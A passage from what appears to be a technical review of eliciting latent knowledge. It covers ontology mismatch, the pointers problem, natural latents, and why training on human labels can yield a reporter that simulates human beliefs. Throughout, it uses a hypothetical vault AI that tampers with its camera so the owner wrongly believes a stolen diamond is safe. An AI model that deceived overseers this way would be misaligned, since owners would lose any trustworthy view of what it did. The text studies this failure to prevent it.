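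The old ontology has no state in which the diamond is gone but the camera still shows it, so the map has to get either the diamond or the picture wrong. A person would keep the diamond right, because that is what "absent" means, but de Blanc's first desideratum rules out using the states' names. The map can depend only on how the states behave and what they look like, and a successful forgery is made to look as if the diamond is still there.

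### The pointers problem

De Blanc's agent carries its own goal from one model to the next. When an AI has to serve a person, one ontology is the AI's and the other is the person's, and nobody can write the person's down as a matrix. In *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth (2020) explains why it is hard to carry the person's goal into the AI's model.

Wentworth starts with what people care about. People sense light and sound, infer from them that there are trees, cars and other people, and value the things they infer. In his terms, a person's utility function takes latent variables in that person's world model as inputs. People also want those variables to actually have good values, whatever they come to believe. For instance, someone may hope that a friend who disappeared ten years ago is living happily, even if they never find out.

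The variables a person's preferences depend on may match nothing in the AI's model, or nothing in the world. Wentworth's example is a person who wants ghosts to be happy. Other variables are real, but the person never estimates them. For example, people care about the happiness of strangers they will never think of. This is possible because choosing between two actions only requires estimating what those actions would change.

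An AI also cannot identify the variables by asking people to rank outcomes they can see. Suppose it shows someone pictures from possible worlds, one of which has a genocide in an obscure country. The person will probably miss it and rank that world as high as one without the genocide. If a few of the pictures come from news reports and show mass graves, the person will rank those worlds low. The AI may conclude that people object only to genocides that are reported in the news.

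A comment on *The Pointers Problem* puts this in a formula. Let $o$ be what a person observes, $a$ the person's action and $z$ the latent variables. Averaging over $z$ with the person's own beliefs gives a new utility function,

$$u'(o,a) = \sum_z P(z \mid o, a)\, u(o, a, z),$$

and someone who maximised $u'$ would make exactly the same choices as someone who maximised $u$. It is the same kind of sum that Hibbard used to compute a reward. He knew $u$ and wanted the total, whereas an AI that watches a person's choices learns at most about the total and has to guess $u$.

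Suppose two owners who have never heard of false pictures both believe that the diamond is there with probability 0.99 when the camera shows it and 0.01 when it doesn't. One values the diamond at 1. The other cares only about the screen, and values a picture of the diamond at 0.99 and a picture of an empty pedestal at 0.01. Both owners assign the same expected value to each picture, so their choices will never differ. But an AI that knows about false pictures should treat them very differently, because the second owner would be just as satisfied with a false picture of the diamond as with a true one.

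Having people rank the AI's proposed actions instead of pictures helps only when they can follow the plans. Some actions would not fit their world models, just as genetic engineering would not have fitted a premodern one. The AI's predictions may be wrong if it plans with a person's model, but the person's utility function may be undefined in the AI's own model.

### Replies and variations

Wentworth took the name of the problem from posts by Abram Demski, who later separated several difficulties that readers were running together:

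- People lack the computing power to evaluate their own values over a whole world, so someone has to say what a better evaluation would be.
- Designers need some compact way to direct an AI towards people's values before anyone can describe those values in full.
- Behaviour fits many utility functions. Stuart Armstrong has shown that a preference for simple explanations does not rule out badly wrong ones, including the right function with its sign reversed.
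- The AI's ontology may lack the variables that people value.
- An AI that tries to satisfy people's values may find it easiest to change the values.

Demski reads Wentworth's argument as mostly about the mismatch between ontologies and partly about the computing-power problem. He illustrates the mismatch with depression. People treat it as one hidden cause of many symptoms, though many psychologists see a set of conditions that reinforce one another. An AI that tracked each condition separately might be very good at relieving them and still have no variable for depression. Such an AI would be wrong to aim at convincing people that depression is gone.

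Demski would have the AI use whichever model the person believes tracks depression well. Patients can trust an excellent psychiatrist's estimate over their own even if they can't follow the theory behind it. This approach replaces the search for a neutral translation between the two ontologies with the person's own standards for what counts as a better model. But it relies heavily on people's judgement of models they can't read.

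Demski replied to Wentworth that an AI that combined a person's utility function with its own beliefs could make plans the person has good reason to distrust, for example if it believed that the moon was made of blue cheese. Demski argued that the AI should therefore learn people's beliefs as well as their values, specifically the beliefs they would endorse on reflection, because their actual beliefs are often poor. In Demski's view, this loses nothing, because if people would trust the AI's learned model, an AI that reasons from their endorsed beliefs will trust it too. Wentworth largely agrees, but he also expects that a general method for finding correspondences exists and could report an error in cases like the ghosts.

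The ghosts may not be much of a problem. A person can want ghosts to be happy if there are any, and an AI that knows there are none doesn't need to do anything to satisfy that preference. Demski answered with a harder case, in which someone justifies almost every value by saying that it pleases the ancestors, then learns that there are no ancestors to please. That person could drop those values, keep them on new grounds, reinterpret "pleasing the ancestors" more abstractly, or revise only the values that ancestor worship had distorted. It isn't obvious which of these an AI should assume on the person's behalf.

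Vanessa Kosoy objected that a person is a learner and has no fixed world model to translate from. Her proposal defines the reward on a deliberately loose model, which leaves many transition probabilities open. Every detailed hypothesis about the world must then include a map from its states to the loose model's states, and the map must respect the loose model's rules. A detailed state gets the reward of the loose state it maps to. This has the same form as de Blanc's construction, except that the map is part of each hypothesis from the start, so nobody has to search for it afterwards.

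If the loose model said little about how cameras behave, a hypothesis with false pictures could map them to "absent", as the owner would want. But another hypothesis could map them to "present", and the camera's pictures might never distinguish the two hypotheses. Kosoy lists ambiguity between hypotheses that make the same predictions as an open question for her proposal.

Richard Ngo raised the most direct challenge. He argued that a very capable AI will understand English, including what a wiser version of the speaker would want the words to refer to. People can therefore find the right variables in its model by describing them in sentences, which leaves the separate problem of making the AI care. Wentworth replied that it isn't enough for the variables to exist somewhere in the AI, because to reward the right thing, people have to know which ones carry their meaning or have some other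 dependable way to refer to them. Suppose the AI's training rewards it for getting a person to press a button, and the person promises to press it in return for a fusion generator design. The AI may understand the request perfectly and still deliver a design with side effects that the person will notice only after pressing the button.

Much of this disagreement is about where to draw the line between specifying a goal and instilling it. Ngo's premise is much easier to accept now than in 2020, because language models handle ordinary words so well. But a model can use a word as people do while tracking only what people would say about a case, as a human simulator does.

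### Natural latents

Wentworth did not think the problem was hopeless. The concept "tree" picks out a pattern that recurs all over the Earth, so an observer can learn something about other trees by examining one. Even an alien with a very different world model could notice the pattern, because it helps with prediction. The natural abstraction hypothesis generalises this point. *Natural Abstractions* (2023), a critical review of Wentworth's research programme, summarises the hypothesis as the claim that many cognitive systems learn to use similar abstractions.

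*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) looks for conditions that guarantee a translation exists. It considers two models that give the same probabilities to a pair of observable things, $X_1$ and $X_2$, such as two distant parts of a gas. Each model may explain them with its own latent variables. A latent variable $\Lambda$ is natural if it meets two conditions.

**Mediation.** Once $\Lambda$ is known, $X_1$ and $X_2$ carry no further information about each other:

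$$P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\,P(X_2 \mid \Lambda).$$

**Redundancy.** Either observable alone determines $\Lambda$, so $\Lambda = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$ for some functions $f_1$ and $f_2$. In the approximate version, the uncertainty left about $\Lambda$ after seeing either observable, $H(\Lambda \mid X_i)$ in bits, is at most some small $\epsilon$.

The temperature of a gas at equilibrium nearly meets both. Any sizeable chunk of the gas is enough to estimate it, and once the temperature is known, the detailed state of one chunk gives almost no information about the state of a chunk far away.

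Suppose that a person's latent variable and an AI's both satisfy mediation. Wentworth and Lorell prove that the person's variable is guaranteed to be a function of the AI's, whichever mediating variable the AI uses, if and only if the person's variable is also redundant. Redundancy is sufficient because a redundant variable can be computed from either $X_1$ or $X_2$ alone, and the AI's variable, as a mediator, must determine everything the two share. Redundancy is necessary because $X_1$ and $X_2$ are themselves mediators. The AI could use either as its latent variable, so the person's variable must be computable from each of them alone, which is the redundancy condition.

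The result also holds approximately. If the AI's variable mediates to within $\epsilon_{\text{med}}$ bits and the person's is redundant to within $\epsilon_{\text{red}}$ bits, then knowing the AI's variable leaves at most $\epsilon_{\text{med}} + 2\epsilon_{\text{red}}$ bits of uncertainty about the person's.

Wentworth and Lorell work this out for a coin of unknown bias, where every bias from 0 to 1 is initially equally likely. Carol flips the coin in two batches of 1,000. Her concept is the median of the first batch, that is, whether the coin came up mostly heads. The second batch nearly always has the same median, and knowing it leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first, most of it from coins that are almost fair. A model that represents only the coin's bias mediates perfectly between the batches. The theorem therefore guarantees that knowing the bias leaves at most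 $2 \times 0.058$, or about 0.12 bits, of uncertainty about Carol's concept, even though the model has no variable for "mostly heads".

This is the kind of guarantee the vault's owner needs. It would mean that the AI's latent state determines whether the diamond is there, even if no single variable in that state represents the diamond. But it would not give the owner the function that computes the answer from that state. Wentworth and Lorell also acknowledge that two agents would still have to work out which of their words refer to which natural latents.

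### Where the conditions fail

Redundancy is a demanding condition for the things people value. A comment on the online version of *Natural Latents* points out that people often care about things that typical sensors don't come close to determining. With the earlier SmartVault probabilities, seeing the camera's picture under the honest plan leaves only 0.04 bits of uncertainty about the diamond on average. Under the tampering plan it leaves 0.47 bits, all the original uncertainty, because the recording plays whether or not the diamond has gone. The owner could choose other observables, such as the diamond's weight and the way it bends light, but the same argument applies to any sensor that a plan can tamper with. Even without tampering, there may be no two observables that each determine someone else's happiness.

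Even with honest sensors, exact natural latents are rare. They exist only if the two observables are independent once some exact constraint between them is known. *Two Classical Answers to What Do Two Variables Share* (2026) shows how slight noise can eliminate one, using a random bit and its copy. If the copy is perfect, the bit is a natural latent. If a fresh random bit replaces the copy 1% of the time, the two still share 0.955 bits of information, but no informative variable can be computed with certainty from each one alone.

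Approximate natural latents come at a price, which *Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* (2026) works out. Write $I$ for the information, in bits, that one thing carries about another. For any latent variable and any pair of observables,

$$I(\Lambda;X_1 \mid X_2) + I(\Lambda;X_2 \mid X_1) = I(\Lambda;X_1,X_2) - I(X_1;X_2) + I(X_1;X_2 \mid \Lambda).$$

The left side is the part of the concept that one observable reveals and the other does not. The last term is the agreement between the observables that the concept fails to explain. A concept that explains all of the agreement makes that term zero, but it usually must carry more information than the observables share, and the excess appears on the left. When the observables are jointly Gaussian (bell-shaped) and nearly alike, the best fully explanatory concept leaves almost half a bit on each side. A compromise can reduce both kinds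 of error to about a fifth of a bit, but no lower. The series' *Introduction* concedes that the real world is not even approximately Gaussian.

Coarse concepts avoid some of this problem. If two people estimate a die's bias from separate, equally long runs of rolls, seeing the other's run would double each person's data and improve the estimate by half a bit, however long the runs were. But if they only want to know whether sixes come up more than a quarter of the time, they will nearly always agree without sharing data. "Is the diamond on the pedestal?" is a similarly coarse question, so ordinary noise should have little effect on the answer.

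Disagreement about the observables could matter more. The theorem assumes that both models make the same predictions, and Wentworth and Lorell had already shown in *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024) that nearly identical predictions are not enough. In their example, a channel takes in a million random bits. One agent is almost sure that the channel copies them, and the other is almost sure that the output is unrelated noise. Each gives the other's view a probability of about $2^{-50}$, so about 50 bits of evidence, very few compared with a million, would persuade either of them. Yet the first agent's natural latent is the full million-bit message, while the second's contains no information. Wentworth and Lorell have since said that a version of the theory based on program length tolerates approximate agreement.

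An owner and an AI could differ in this way about the vault. An owner who has never heard of tampering gives almost no probability to the camera showing a diamond at night and the pedestal being empty in the morning, while an AI that has planned the swap gives this a high probability.

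## When a model counts as knowing something

An AI that predicts that the pedestal will be empty in the morning seems to know something that the vault's owner doesn't. There is no agreed definition of when the numbers inside a network amount to knowledge, and Christiano and colleagues don't rely on one. They count a training method as successful if the reporter never gives an answer that the model unambiguously "knows" is worse than another. To show that a method fails, a critic must describe a case in which the reporter gives answer $A$ even though the model seems to know that $A'$ is better. Christiano and colleagues list seven features that would make such a case convincing.

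### Seven informal criteria

Let $Z$ be the fact the question is about. In the SmartVault, $Z$ is whether the diamond is on the pedestal at the end of the night. Suppose the diamond is gone, so $A$ is "yes" and $A'$ is "no".

| What the case should show | In the SmartVault |
|---|---|
| The question is plainly about something real, $Z$, both here and in the relevant training examples | The diamond is on the pedestal or it isn't |
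| $A$ and $A'$ are very different answers | "Yes" and "no", with no borderline case such as a chipped stone |
| $Z$ has observable effects that people roughly understand | A working camera shows the diamond, and a visitor can pick it up |
| The model understands how people use the words | It can predict what the owner would say about diamonds, thefts and broken cameras |
| $Z$ matters to the loss, the measure of error that training reduces | The best forecast of a morning inspection depends on $Z$ |
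| A feature of the computation reliably tracks $Z$, and the model predicts better because of it | The internal variable $D$ |
| On this input, that feature gives the output a much lower loss than it would have if $A$ were right | The model forecasts an empty pedestal, and the pedestal is empty |

The last criterion can exclude a predictor that forecasts only the night's camera picture. Under the tampering plan from earlier, the camera shows a diamond with probability 0.999 whether or not the diamond has gone, so the predictor has the same loss either way, $\log_2(1/0.999)$ or about 0.001 bits, and the criterion fails. Suppose instead that the owner opens the vault each morning and the predictor forecasts that view too, giving an empty pedestal a probability of 0.9. Its loss on the morning view is 0.15 bits if the diamond has gone and 3.3 bits if it is still there, so the criterion holds.

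Even without the inspection, the model might clearly know that the camera is playing a recording, for example because live footage would show a guard's torch. A truthful answer about the recording would be enough for the owner to reject the plan.

Christiano and colleagues don't claim that the seven criteria are necessary, and they allow that a case could meet all seven and still leave doubt about what the model knew. They also don't know how to test the criteria in an arbitrary network. They expect a formal definition only once someone has solved the problem, and until then they rely on human judgement. They defend this approach on the grounds that every method they had examined fails in cases where nobody would dispute what the model knew. This is a reasonable way to find flaws in a method, but it is less useful to an owner who wants assurance that none remain.

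### Encoding, computing and believing

The criterion about a feature of the computation combines two older ideas about what gives an internal state its content. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) calls them information and use. The first is that a state represents whatever it reliably correlates with. The second is that a state's content depends on the processing and behaviour it drives. Many philosophers now think a full theory needs both.

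Carrying information about something is not enough to count as knowing it. Light from the diamond leaves minute traces in the vault's walls, so the walls carry information about where the diamond was, but nothing in the building uses those traces. A network can likewise carry details that its later steps don't use. Researchers test whether a network uses a feature by changing that feature and watching the output. Chalmers describes a network that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained on the board game Othello. They found the activity that indicated a black tile on a certain square and changed it to indicate a white one, and the network then made moves more appropriate to a white tile.

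A model may also be able to compute an answer without knowing it. A brilliant detective might work out from the planned actions and the earlier footage that the diamond will disappear, yet the predictor may never draw that conclusion. A predictor could even be a giant table of situations and outcomes, with no feature that tracks the diamond. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, argues that memorisation and table look-up do not fully explain how language models behave, and that the models also process representations of the kind found in biological cognition. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025) reaches a related conclusion using the philosopher Martin Davies's account of tacit knowledge, on which a system tacitly knows a rule if one inner state is the common cause of the many inferences the rule describes.

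Chalmers also separates attitudes that a network stores in its weights from those active in its current computation. The SmartVault's weights might store information about how a video loop works without that information affecting tonight's forecast. The seventh criterion excludes this case because it requires the feature to improve the output on the particular input.

Beliefs, unlike knowledge, can be false. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, call an answer truthful if it is correct, and honest if it gives the value that the model considers most probable. Let $Y$ be the variable in question, $\mathbf{o}$ what the model observes, and $\Pr_A$ the probabilities in the model's own picture of the world. The answer $y$ is honest if

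$$\Pr\nolimits_A(Y=y \mid \mathbf{o}) \;\ge\; \Pr\nolimits_A(Y=\hat y \mid \mathbf{o}) \quad\text{for every alternative } \hat y.$$

A reporter attached to a mistaken predictor can therefore be honest but wrong. An honest answer can also be unhelpful. "Yes, the diamond is there" counts as honest even if the model assigns it a probability of only 51%, but the diamond's owner would rather know the probability. The definition also assumes that the model's picture of the world contains the same variables as the world itself, which sets aside the problem of differing ontologies. Friedl and colleagues acknowledge this and ask what an honest answer would be if the variable in the question matched nothing in the model.

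A model can also represent a theft without believing that one will happen. As Chalmers points out, the same content could belong to a belief, a goal or a supposition. The SmartVault's predictor always works from a supposition, because it calculates what would happen if the system carried out a candidate plan. "It knows the diamond is gone" is therefore shorthand for "it knows the diamond would be gone under that plan."

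Philosophers disagree about whether any of this counts as "belief". *AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues that many philosophical accounts imply that language agents have beliefs, although an account based on the detailed workings of human cognition might not. Chalmers avoids much of the dispute by allowing "generalized" attitudes that don't require a mind, so even a thermostat can represent a temperature. That weaker notion is enough to define a reward, which only requires a state that tracks the diamond and guides the forecast.

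Other researchers look for evidence of belief in a model's behaviour. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) measures whether a model's answers stay consistent across related questions, and finds that larger models pass more often. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) tests whether a model's different outputs fit a single belief state, but leaves open whether belief requires a particular kind of internal state. Models' outputs do not always fit together. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) found that irrelevant evidence lowered models' confidence, contrary to the Bayesian assumptions it tested.

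Consistency is weak evidence about a reporter. Someone who has watched the faked footage believes that the diamond is on the pedestal, that nobody came in and that the camera works. Those beliefs are consistent, so a human simulator that reports them would pass a consistency test while giving the owner the wrong answer.

### Narrow questions

Christiano and colleagues limit the problem to narrow questions, which already mean something to people and have an unambiguous answer for anyone who understands what happened. A reporter doesn't have to explain new concepts or settle borderline cases. They think answering narrow questions may be enough for safety, because if it is unclear whether people are alive and healthy, something has already gone wrong.

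The main question is why things look normal. The expected explanation is that the diamond stayed in the vault and its light reached a working camera. In every alternative, such as a forgery or a recording, the picture looks right only because someone deliberately made it look right. The reporter only has to indicate that the expected explanation is false. It may add that the picture came about "by chance" or for reasons the owner wouldn't understand, but it doesn't have to describe the trick. Four hard cases show which questions this approach can settle.

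Even if an AI describes the world as constantly changing fields, it should still say yes when asked whether this is the chair someone sat on a minute ago, because "the same chair" explains why the chair looks the same now as it did then. If someone has secretly swapped in a lookalike, it is clearly wrong to say that the chair looks the same because nothing has happened to it. That answer is just as wrong if someone replaced the chair one small piece at a time. Philosophers have long argued over whether a ship remains the same ship after people have replaced all its planks. The AI can leave that question open and still say that the ship looks the same because people chose similar planks.

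Suppose people think that bad air, or miasma, causes flu, while the AI's model contains viruses. If ten guests fall ill after a party, the AI should say that miasma was present, because something real causes the pattern of illness that people use the word to explain. If someone poisoned the guests one by one instead, "miasma" would be the wrong answer, because the illnesses only imitate that pattern. Christiano and colleagues wouldn't count a failure here against a method, because the theory of miasma supports few unambiguous statements.

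Suppose Bob's brain contains tiny machines, and he picks 7 as a random number. "Randomness" is an acceptable explanation even if the machines changed the result, because people have no more detailed model of such choices. But if a machine has replaced the part of his brain that recalls facts, and he says that Paris is the capital of France, it would be clearly wrong to say that he answered because he learned it at school. The first case shows that narrow questions can't distinguish noise from a clever plan that works through causes people don't understand, so Christiano and colleagues need some other protection against subtle manipulation.

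If an AI assembles a strawberry from atoms, people may disagree about whether the result is really a strawberry, but it clearly did not come from a strawberry plant. If the AI also made the plant, the owner can ask where the plant came from, and so on back to a plant that existed before the AI did anything unusual.

A discussion of *implications of automated ontology identification* describes a surgical robot that turns a pet dog into its mirror image, down to the molecules. Every organ works, which misleadingly suggests that the dog is healthy, but it will starve because it can't use any food on Earth. A mirrored diamond, by contrast, would be just as good as the original. Someone who had never heard of mirror-image molecules would see no reason to treat the dog and the diamond differently, so knowing when the word "healthy" no longer applies seems to require knowing what people value about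 dogs.

One participant replied that the reporter could answer "ambiguous" in such cases, and the planner could then search for plans that get a clear yes. This works if the reporter can detect the ambiguity. Asking about causal history also helps, because neither the mirrored dog nor the mirrored diamond has the expected history. But the owner would then reject a harmless plan for the diamond.

### Can some mapping make any answer true?

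All of this assumes that some fact determines which internal feature means "the diamond is there". The most fundamental objection is that almost any set of answers can be made true of a network if the mapping from features to words has enough freedom. Suppose the predictor has a different latent state on each of 120 nights, and the owner has labelled 100 of them. If a mapping may assign yes or no to any state, then $2^{20}$ mappings, about a million, agree with every label and differ only on the other 20 nights.

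The philosopher Hilary Putnam used an argument of this kind around 1980 to show that the truth of our sentences cannot by itself fix what our words refer to. Take any rearrangement $\pi$ of all the objects in the world. Let each name that referred to $a$ now refer to $\pi(a)$, and let each predicate that applied to the objects in a set $F$ now apply to those in $\pi(F)$. Since

$$\pi(a) \in \pi(F) \quad\text{exactly when}\quad a \in F,$$

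every sentence keeps its truth value, even though "the diamond" may now refer to a spoon. A related result in logic, Gödel's completeness theorem, guarantees that any consistent set of first-order sentences is true under some interpretation. A reporter could therefore work out what the owner would say and then construct an interpretation of the latent state that makes it true. Formally it would be translating, but its answers would be those of a human simulator.

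One reply is to limit the mapping's complexity. A table of arbitrary answers grows by one bit with each night it covers, while a rule that locates the diamond stays the same length. With enough labelled nights, the rule is shorter. But a rule that describes how people interpret videos can also be short, so simplicity alone doesn't rule out the human simulator.

Another reply is to demand that the feature play the right causal role. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, trace it to a neighbouring debate about when a physical system carries out a computation. Putnam and others had suggested that it does so if some mapping matches the system's successive states to the computation's. Critics objected that such mappings are too easy to find, and Chalmers answered that the causal relations among the system's parts must match as well.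 Geiger and colleagues make this precise for a network $\mathcal{L}$ and a simpler, readable model $\mathcal{H}$. They require

$$\tau(\mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{L}_i)) = \mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)}),$$

where $i$ is a change to the network, $\omega(i)$ is the corresponding change to the readable model, and $\tau$ translates the network's states. Changing the network, running it and translating the result must give the same answer as making the matching change in the readable model and running that.

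In the SmartVault, this test distinguishes two variables that agree on 99% of nights without tampering. Under the tampering plan, switching $D$ should change the forecast for the morning inspection but not the forecast of tonight's picture. Switching $W$, which tracks that picture, should do the reverse.

But the causal test isn't enough by itself. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that, under fairly weak assumptions, any neural network passes such tests for any algorithm if there is no limit on the mapping between the network's state and the algorithm's variables. They also tested language models with random weights on completing sentences such as "Ann and Tom met, and Tom gave a book to", where the answer is Ann. They replaced part of the network's state with its value from another sentence and checked whether the output changed as the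 algorithm predicted. With a sufficiently flexible mapping, it did 100% of the time, although the networks couldn't do the task.

Restricting the mapping to linear functions, which only take weighted sums of the network's numbers, removes this problem. But there is evidence that networks encode some information non-linearly, which a linear mapping could miss. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to choose how much flexibility to allow. They did find that a simpler mapping is enough for a perfect score as training progresses, which suggests a partial answer. The simplicity of the mapping needed may be better evidence of what a network has learned than the existence of some mapping. Geiger and colleagues also stress generalisation, and a mapping that correctly predicts the effects of new changes is less likely to be contrived. Even so, *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations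 Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that the mapping between a network and a readable model is not unique.

Putnam answered causal replies by arguing that saying "diamond" refers to whatever has the right causal connection to our use of the word only adds one more sentence, which a rearranged interpretation can also make true. David Lewis responded in 1984 that a constraint on reference limits the possible interpretations if it actually holds, whether or not anyone states it. Lewis's response is easy to accept for networks, because a designer who searches only linear mappings, and tests them by changing features, narrows the candidates without adding any sentence that needs interpreting.

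*Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2023) defends a causal view of reference, on which language models' words can refer because the training text has a history connecting it to real things. That history doesn't distinguish $D$ from $W$, though, because a predictor would have acquired both from footage of real diamonds.

### Flint's reply to Christiano

Even if a model knows something, people may not be able to extract it without doing the underlying science themselves. Alex Flint raised this worry in 2020, in *Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information*. He imagines a world that has machine learning but not Newton's mechanics. People there train a network on a few hundred days of planetary positions, and it predicts future positions accurately. Presumably the network has in some sense discovered the law of gravity, but nobody can read the law off its weights. If people train it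 to describe what is going on, they can't check its descriptions against the law, because they don't know it. They can only reward descriptions for being short and plausible, and such descriptions may be false.

Flint concluded that searching for a model that scores well on its outputs won't produce one that people can trust to explain itself. In Flint's view, people have to look inside the model and understand how it works, or design it from parts they understand. Christiano praised the summary but replied that search was far outperforming design in AI. He hoped AI systems might eventually do the designing, but meanwhile preferred to prepare for a world that relies on search.

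A commenter questioned the premise, since ancient astronomers predicted movements in the sky without Newton's mechanics. The seven criteria support this doubt. Good forecasts over a few hundred days don't show that any feature of the network tracks gravity, because a set of well-fitted cycles might forecast equally well.

The example is harder than the SmartVault because people in Flint's world have no concept of universal gravitation, so asking for the law isn't a narrow question, whereas the vault's owner knows what a diamond is. It is easier because people can test a proposed law of gravity against tides and falling stones, wherever the law came from. The owner has no such test for a reporter's answer that the diamond is safe if the plan has made every later observation agree with that answer.

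## Why training on human labels may not yield an honest reporter

The vault's owner can't check a reporter's answer about a perfect forgery. But the owner could label the nights that are easy to judge, train a reporter to reproduce those labels, and hope that it stays honest on the harder nights. Christiano and colleagues find this plausible at first sight, because translating what the predictor has already computed may be the most natural way to answer a question. Most of their 2021 report explains why this approach can't be relied on.

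### Two reporters that agree on every easy night

They start by supposing that the predictor and the owner both think with a Bayesian network, which is a set of variables joined by arrows from each variable to those that depend on it. Each variable has a table of the probabilities of its values, given the values of the variables that point to it. Together, the tables determine the probability of every possible situation. Inference means fixing the values that are known and calculating the probabilities of the rest.

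The table below describes two small, invented networks for the vault. Both include the plan and the video but have different variables in between.

| | Predictor's network | Owner's network |
|---|---|---|
| Variables that depend on the plan | $c$, the material on the pedestal (carbon crystal, glass or nothing) | $H$, whether the diamond is there |
| | $m$, what the camera transmits (live or stored frames) | $T$, whether someone has tampered with the camera |
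| The video depends on | $c$ and $m$ | $H$ and $T$ |

A direct translator converts the predictor's variables into the owner's. It sets $H$ to "yes" when $c$ is a carbon crystal, sets $T$ to "yes" when $m$ is stored frames, and answers from those values. Under the earlier tampering plan, the predictor assigns a probability of 0.1 to the diamond still being there, so the direct translator answers that it is gone.

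A human simulator takes only the plan and the predicted video from the predictor, and then repeats the inference that the owner would make. Suppose the owner can't follow the plan and gives the diamond even odds of surviving the night. The owner also allows a 1% chance of tampering that makes the camera show a diamond whatever happens, and otherwise trusts the camera completely. After seeing a diamond on the screen, the owner would believe that it is there with probability

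$$P(H \mid \text{diamond on screen}) = \frac{0.5}{0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.01} \approx 0.99,$$

so the human simulator answers that the diamond is safe.

The owner could get training labels by running the vault with a weak AI that tampers only in ways anyone would notice. The first three nights below are examples.

| What happens | Owner's label | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
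| The vault keeps the thief out | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| The thief takes the diamond in full view | Gone | Gone | Gone |
| The thief visibly hangs a photograph over the lens and takes the diamond | Gone | Gone | Gone |
| The system feeds the camera stored frames and lets the thief take the diamond | No reliable label | Gone | Safe |

Gradient descent, the usual training procedure, could produce either reporter. Both have zero error on the first three nights, and nothing else in the labels distinguishes them. If training produces the human simulator, the planner will again favour plans that fool people.

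In one sense, the human simulator fits the labels more accurately than an honest reporter does. A person produced the labels by looking at videos, and the simulator reproduces exactly that process.

### When one label in a hundred is wrong

So far the labels have been perfect. Now suppose the owner mislabels 100 of 10,000 nights because, in dim light, the owner can't tell a glass copy from the diamond. The predictor can, since $c$ distinguishes glass from crystal. The direct translator therefore contradicts the label on those 100 nights. The human simulator reproduces each of these mistakes, so it matches all 10,000 labels.

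If training measures error in bits, the best the direct translator can do is to give each of its answers 99% confidence. Its average loss per label is then

$$-0.99\log_2 0.99 - 0.01\log_2 0.01 \approx 0.081 \text{ bits},$$

or about 808 bits over the whole set, while the human simulator's loss is close to zero. Training would have to favour the direct translator by more than 808 bits for some other reason, such as its being simpler, to make up the difference. An advantage of 100 bits would survive eight wrong labels in 10,000 but not nine. Collecting more data of the same quality makes things worse, because the gap grows with every new batch of labels.

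This applies only to mistakes that a model of the owner can predict. If the owner had pressed the wrong button at random, neither reporter could have predicted it, and the mistake would penalize both equally.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had earlier described much the same problem, concentrated on bad labels. Christiano and colleagues mostly set them aside because they see several ways to reduce the damage. Training could penalise an answer only when people are confident that another answer is better. An AI critic could point out how a label might be mistaken. Researchers could also look for the few labels that do most to push training towards the human simulator, and recheck or discard them. None of this helps if the honest reporter and the human simulator fit perfect labels equally well, which is the case Christiano and colleagues spend most of their effort on.

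### A game of proposals and counterexamples

Their method is a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a way to train the reporter. The breaker describes a world in which that training might fail, including how the predictor works inside. The builder then says which reporter the training should find in that world, and the breaker describes a bad one that would score at least as well. The builder can still argue that the breaker's world contradicts itself, or that training would find the good reporter after all. If neither argument works, the builder needs a new proposal.

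The breaker's world only has to be possible, not likely, but the bad reporter's answer in it has to be an unambiguous failure in the sense given earlier. Under these rules, the human simulator is already a counterexample to the plan of labelling easy nights.

### Labels from people who know more

The human simulator above imitates someone who watched a video, so one natural response is to get the labels from someone who knows more.

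For instance, a trusted person could operate the vault, try to fool colleagues who are watching, and then record what happened. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred flaws that a person could think of. The operator thinks of flaws 7, 9 and 42, and exploits number 9. An observer who reviews the same actions thinks of 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign of them, and concludes that the camera is fine. A reporter that imitates the observer makes the same mistake, while a direct translator reports that the camera was compromised.

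But training could instead find a reporter that imitates a much more thorough observer. This reporter checks all hundred flaws, finds number 9 and matches the operator's label. It misses the trick only if the predictor missed it too, and then the direct translator is also wrong, so the labels again don't distinguish the two reporters. Their answers differ later, when the vault's AI exploits something nobody would think to check, such as a physical effect in the camera's transistors that corrupts its memory.

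AI assistants might close that gap by doing research, explaining the results to people, and helping the operator devise tricks that no unaided person could. Several proposals, including debates between AI systems, aim to keep such assistants trustworthy. Christiano and colleagues doubt that these proposals are free of problems but assume for the sake of argument that they work.

Even then, the cost may be too high. Gradient descent trained the predictor without producing any explanation of what it learned. A network that predicts how proteins fold could be far cheaper to train than one that can also explain why a particular protein folds as it does. Christiano and colleagues want a method that adds only a little to the cost of training the predictor, because they worry that people would otherwise have strong incentives to build the system without it. On that budget, the assistants may never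 match the predictor's knowledge. A reporter that simulates the best-informed people the budget can produce would match every label and still miss any trick those people could not detect.

Their last attempt of this kind, imitative generalization, searches directly for the changes to people's model that would most improve their predictions. The best such model might have no variable for a diamond, so people who adopted it could predict the video very well without knowing how to label it.

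### Preferring a reporter for its form

If the labels can't separate the two reporters, perhaps something about how they compute their answers can. Training would then minimise

$$\text{error on the labels} + \lambda \times \text{penalty},$$

where $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. With perfect labels both reporters have zero error, so the one with the smaller penalty wins. Christiano and colleagues try five penalties.

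**Complexity.** A human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people think the world works, including the relations between its variables. A direct translator may be simpler, because it only has to say where each human concept appears in the predictor, but the length of that description depends on the predictor. A precise example uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to three simple rules. The predictor tracks every cell. The people in this world see only how many cells are alive in each large block, and they think in terms of objects, such as a thing of size five that drifts diagonally. A direct translator must store the exact pattern of cells behind each kind of object, so its length grows in proportion to the size of the patterns. A human simulator needs only the rules for how objects behave, which grow more slowly. Once the patterns are large enough,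 a penalty on complexity favours the simulator.

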